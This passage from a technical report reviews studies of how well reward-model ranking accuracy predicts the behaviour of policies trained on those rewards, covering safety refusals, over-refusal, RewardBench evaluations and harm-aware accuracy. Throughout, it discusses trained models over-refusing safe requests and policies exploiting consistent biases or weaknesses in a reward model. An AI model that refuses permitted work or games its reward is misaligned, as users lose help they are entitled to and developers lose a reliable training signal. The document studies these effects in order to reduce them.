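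Soft refusals are a clearer case. The total reward misranked only 0.51% of the comparisons, yet Mu and colleagues found that the policy wrote soft refusals in poor style. They improved the style, without harming the other safety results, by raising the number of soft-refusal prompts in the training mix from about a quarter of the number of compliance prompts to roughly the same number. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal to compliance prompts also traded safety off against over-refusal. The reward was the same throughout, so its error rate can't predict any of these differences.

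The experiment with four sizes of grader allows a closer comparison, because Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized policy with each grader and separately reported the error rates given earlier. They don't compare the two sets of results, so the interpretation that follows is this report's.

On safe requests, the error rate fell from 32.67% with the smallest grader to 1.52% with the largest, and over-refusal after training also fell. On hard refusals, the error rate fell with each increase in grader size, from 5.18% to 0.28%, but the style of the policy's refusals was good with a small grader, worse with intermediate sizes, and good again with the largest. The amount of disallowed content hardly changed.

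Mu and colleagues suggest that a small grader mainly encourages refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well. With a somewhat better grader, they suggest, the policy learns to refuse less often but doesn't learn good style, and it learns both only with the largest grader. If that's right, the reward for safe requests affected how the policy refused dangerous ones. A ranking test scores each prompt separately, so it would miss this effect even if its labels were perfect.

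The differences in hard-refusal error rates are also so small that they predict almost nothing about style. By the counts inferred earlier, the three larger graders made fewer than ten errors each. The compliance error rates, by contrast, differ greatly.

### The experiments of 2024

Four graders are too few to establish a pattern. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models of varying quality from one language model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, by reversing a different share of the labels in each one's training data. They let each reward model in turn stand in for the true reward and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench and how well it worked as a training signal:

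normalised drop ratio = (true reward after training on the copy − true reward before training) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward before training)

Suppose the average true reward is 1.0 before training, 3.0 after training on the true reward and 2.5 after training on the copy. The ratio is then 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so training on the copy produced three quarters of the gain from training on the true reward. A higher ratio is better, even though Wen and colleagues call what they measure "policy regret".

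The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 when the reward model only picked the best of n completions, and 0.610 when the policy was trained with PPO. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The design probably makes ranking accuracy look like a better predictor of the policy's behaviour than it usually is. All ten reward models share the same base, which is also the policy's starting point, and they differ only in how many labels were wrong. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas a reward model that overrates refusals has a consistent bias that the policy can exploit on every prompt.

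Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy ought to predict if a reward model's errors really were random. Assume that a completion's score is its true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, with variances σᵣ² and σ². Choosing completions that score one point higher then gains, on average, only

d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

points of true reward. The accuracy on random pairs depends on the same two variances. Wen and colleagues calculate it numerically, but for normal distributions it simplifies to

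accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, meaning that half of every apparent gain is real. At 90% accuracy, d is about 0.90, and at 99% it is 0.999. If this model held, a developer could use accuracy alone to judge how much of the score to believe.

The link between ranking accuracy and behaviour didn't hold for all of the 90 pairs. When one reward model supplied the true reward, choosing the best of more and more completions lowered that reward almost not at all. When another supplied it, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those in the first case.

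The most useful pairs for a ranking test depended on how the reward model was used. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when it was measured on pairs with one completion from near the top of the true ranking and one from the middle. For best-of-n selection, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked best. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring completions, so that mistakes near the top matter more. In Mu and colleagues' test, this would mean that comparing an ideal refusal with a slightly wordy one is more informative about training than comparing it with a bomb recipe, which most decent reward models will rank correctly.

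Using more completions per prompt made ranking accuracy a slightly better predictor. With five instead of two, the correlation for PPO rose from 0.642 to 0.671. If people compare the completions two at a time, the benefit for PPO disappears once the number of human comparisons is held constant. Extra completions are more worthwhile when a language model writes them to have a known ranking, as in the method of Mu and colleagues.

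Wen and colleagues also compared categories of prompt and found that, under PPO, accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.533 with results on safety prompts and 0.611 with results on ordinary chat. They suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO, which would fit the U shape that Mu and colleagues found in refusals.

Frick and colleagues computed 12 measures of reward-model quality in 12 domains, then tested which of them predicted how people would judge language models trained using those reward models. Nine well-regarded reward models of the time each scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and another became the rejected one. The researchers then trained Llama separately on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot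 Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained language models over six days in September 2024.

The policies' Arena scores ended up close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216. On the usual scale for such scores, that gap means visitors would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without any of this training, so four of the nine reward models apparently produced no improvement. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

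Plain pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these scores best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 chatbots in the right order had almost no correlation with the scores, presumably because averaging over many answers hides mistakes on individual ones. Accuracy on questions with a checkable answer was a less useful predictor. InternLM2-20B-Reward did better on those questions than the 7-billion-parameter version (63% against 60%), but the policy trained with it scored lower (1173 against 1204).

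How well accuracy predicted the results depended heavily on the test set. Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. On the human votes, the best predictor was close to a reward model's lowest accuracy across the categories, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues think that training can exploit a weakness in any domain. This is another reason to report compliance, hard refusals and soft refusals separately.

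The reported overall correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and DPO results is 0.77. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, without adjusting for the selection of the best of many measures. This is good evidence that accuracy helped predict DPO results, but how much it helped remains uncertain.

### Choosing answers and training policies in RewardBench 2

A year later, with many more reward models available, Malik and colleagues had 113 of them each pick the best of 16 answers written by one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The questions came from seven benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

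This is the strongest result in favour of ranking accuracy, but the task closely resembles the test, with 16 answers to choose from instead of four. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether a refusal was appropriate.

With PPO, however, higher ranking accuracy made no measurable difference above some threshold. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before this training. Poor reward models gave poor results, as their low benchmark scores suggested. The decent ones all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a version trained by DPO, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

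Some high-scoring reward models did worse than those on the plateau. Most of these had a different lineage from the policy, meaning that they started from a different post-trained model. For example, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but training the former with a reward model built on the latter worked poorly. Results also dropped, though by less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found a gap between matched and mismatched lineages.

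They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Mu and colleagues' test can't detect a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the policy either, because it scores stored completions and never involves the policy. A company that trains both from the same base avoids the problem, but one that buys a reward model might not, even if that model has a very low error rate.

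### Errors that help training

All these studies count every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues challenge that assumption for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Their theory treats a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and it sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
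| A bad completion scores higher than the best one | harmful: the policy can learn the bad completion |
| A bad but common completion gets a middling score | harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| A completion gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | benign, unless the completion is one of the best |
| A completion that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | benign |
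| A mediocre but common completion gets too low a score | can be beneficial |

The last row is the surprising one. To see how it works, suppose a policy answers a dangerous request with an ideal refusal 1% of the time and with a chatty refusal 40% of the time. The remaining 59% consists of 59 different harmful answers at 1% each. The true rewards are 1 for the ideal refusal, 0.8 for the chatty one and −1 for the harmful answers, so the policy's average is −0.26. As in the previous section, the push on each completion is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

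ideal refusal: 0.01 × (1 + 0.26) = 0.013

chatty refusal: 0.40 × (0.8 + 0.26) = 0.424

The chatty refusal gets a push more than 30 times as large because the policy writes it more often. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the ideal refusal's probability falls at first. By the time the policy writes almost nothing but chatty refusals, the average reward is close to 0.8, all the pushes are tiny and learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best completion is rare enough at the start.

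If the reward wrongly gives the chatty refusal −1, the average drops to −0.98, the push on the chatty refusal becomes −0.008, and the push on the ideal refusal becomes 0.020. Training then moves the policy directly towards the ideal refusal, even though the reward now scores a chatty refusal the same as a recipe.

For a safety rule, I'd hesitate to call this error beneficial, and so should a developer.

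Until it switches to the ideal refusal, the policy keeps giving harmful answers more than half the time. Under the true rewards, it soon stops giving them but gets stuck on refusals whose only flaw is that they are too long. Mu and colleagues largely avoid this trade-off because their policy first learns to imitate ideal completions.

Shang and colleagues found the same problem in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving credit for partial success could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model was initially about equally likely to follow either instruction,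 both rewards tended to work well. A rule-based reward is a sum over traits, so it also gives credit for partial success, and a policy could learn to include the apology but never learn to leave out the lecture.

### Harm-aware accuracy

From this theory, Shang and colleagues derive a new measure. Ordinary accuracy counts a prompt as correct if the preferred completion outscores all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if all the others score below the policy's average, because training will then tend to discourage them anyway. A prompt passes if

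highest score among the worse completions < max(score of the preferred completion, V)

where V is the average score of completions that the policy itself writes for that prompt. The harm-aware accuracy is the share of prompts that pass.

In the section on centring, the ideal refusal for prompt B scored −3.0 and the other three completions scored −3.5, −2.8 and −4.2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error because the judgmental refusal, at −2.8, scored higher than the ideal one. If the policy's own completions average −3.2, the threshold is the larger of −3.0 and −3.2, which is −3.0, and the prompt still fails. If they average −2.5, the threshold rises to −2.5 and the prompt passes.

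That second result should worry a developer who tests behaviour rules, because an average of −2.5 means that the ideal refusal also scores below the policy's average. Training would therefore discourage it along with the judgmental one. Discouraging both answers may do no harm in ordinary preference data, where the preferred answer is often only the better of two mediocre ones. But in a test against written rules, the preferred completion is ideal by definition, which is the exception that Shang and colleagues make in their theory. The measure suits pairs of flawed and disallowed completions better. If the disallowed one scores higher but both are below the policy's average, the mistake is probably benign for now.

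To test the measure, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, three times with each of 13 reward models. For every language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward. They also calculated how much of the largest possible gain a developer would miss by choosing the most accurate reward model. If the largest gain from any reward model is 0.20 and the chosen one produces a gain of 0.15, the developer misses 25%.

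Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy on both counts, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to completions that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a single correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy is more believable because it recurred across several datasets and language models.

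These experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, both as the true reward and to determine which completions were better when measuring accuracy. A reward model that shares ArmoRM's quirks would therefore look both accurate and effective. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they used a different reward model as the true reward, and when a GPT model judged the trained models' answers, so the weak correlations don't seem to be specific to ArmoRM. None of these judges scored answers against a behaviour policy.

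### A more accurate judge for the prompts in training

Some newer work is more encouraging about ranking accuracy, at least when developers improve it on the prompts they train on. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that reveal private details in messages they send for a user. As with refusals, the right behaviour depends on the request, and an agent can also err by leaving out too much.

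The dataset contains 3,516 human annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. During training, a language model judge reads the annotations for two earlier responses to the same prompt, then scores the agent's new responses against each other in pairs, from −2 to +2. It compares each pair in both orders, and a response's reward is its average margin over the others.

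Tamber and colleagues report that the annotations made the judge more reliable, and that small open-weight agents trained with this reward improved strongly on their own dataset and on existing privacy benchmarks. The method could also beat a reward model trained on the same annotations but not given them when scoring. A better judge therefore coincided with a better policy, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the annotations also give the judge information about the prompts used in the training run.

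Disagreement between annotators also limits accuracy in this setting. Two annotators agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time, so a judge that agreed with a single annotator much more often than that would be suspicious. Written rules that settle most cases in advance allow much lower error rates, which is one reason to be careful when applying results about human preferences to Mu and colleagues' test.

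### Why the studies disagree

The main results vary widely:

| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge of the outcome | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best of n | another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best of 16 | benchmarks | 0.87 |
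| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | benchmarks | plateau |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | another reward model | below 0.4 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the range of accuracies. If a study compares only good reward models, differences in accuracy are small and other influences dominate. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a correlation of r across all reward models, and a study uses a selection whose accuracies have only u times the full standard deviation. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the selection is

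r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.75 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.32, so the same underlying relation would look strong in one study and weak in another. The graders in Mu and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Their compliance error rates cover a wide range and track over-refusal, while their hard-refusal error rates cover a narrow range and don't track style. The plateau reported by Malik and colleagues also fits. But range can't be the whole explanation, because Shang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with widely varying benchmark scores.

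Ranking accuracy also predicts the trained model's behaviour better when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened as they had GPT-4o reword a larger share of the test prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. Mu and colleagues' test should benefit from this similarity, because their test and training prompts come from the same collection. Some of the remaining gap may depend on whether the reward model and the policy share a lineage. All of Wen and colleagues' reward models came from the same model as the policy, whereas Shang and colleagues' four policies came from three families, so no reward model could match them all.

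How well ranking accuracy predicts the trained model's behaviour probably depends most on the optimiser. Picking the best of n completions leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the scores, which is also what accuracy measures. It shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for the best of 16. PPO can shift the distribution much further, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty. Its results also depend on the size of the gaps between scores and on how much the scores vary across the policy's own completions. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, falls between the two. The reward model only chooses pairs from answers written before training, so the policy cannot find new weaknesses in it during training.

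A developer could test directly how well the error rate predicts a trained policy's behaviour. The four graders of Mu and colleagues provide four versions of one reward with very different error rates, and their medium-sized policy took about 0.5% as much computing to train as the large one. Training a small policy several times with each version would show whether fewer errors on safe requests lead to fewer refusals of those requests, and how much the results vary between identical runs. The results might differ for a larger policy, since the best reward model depends on the policy it trains.
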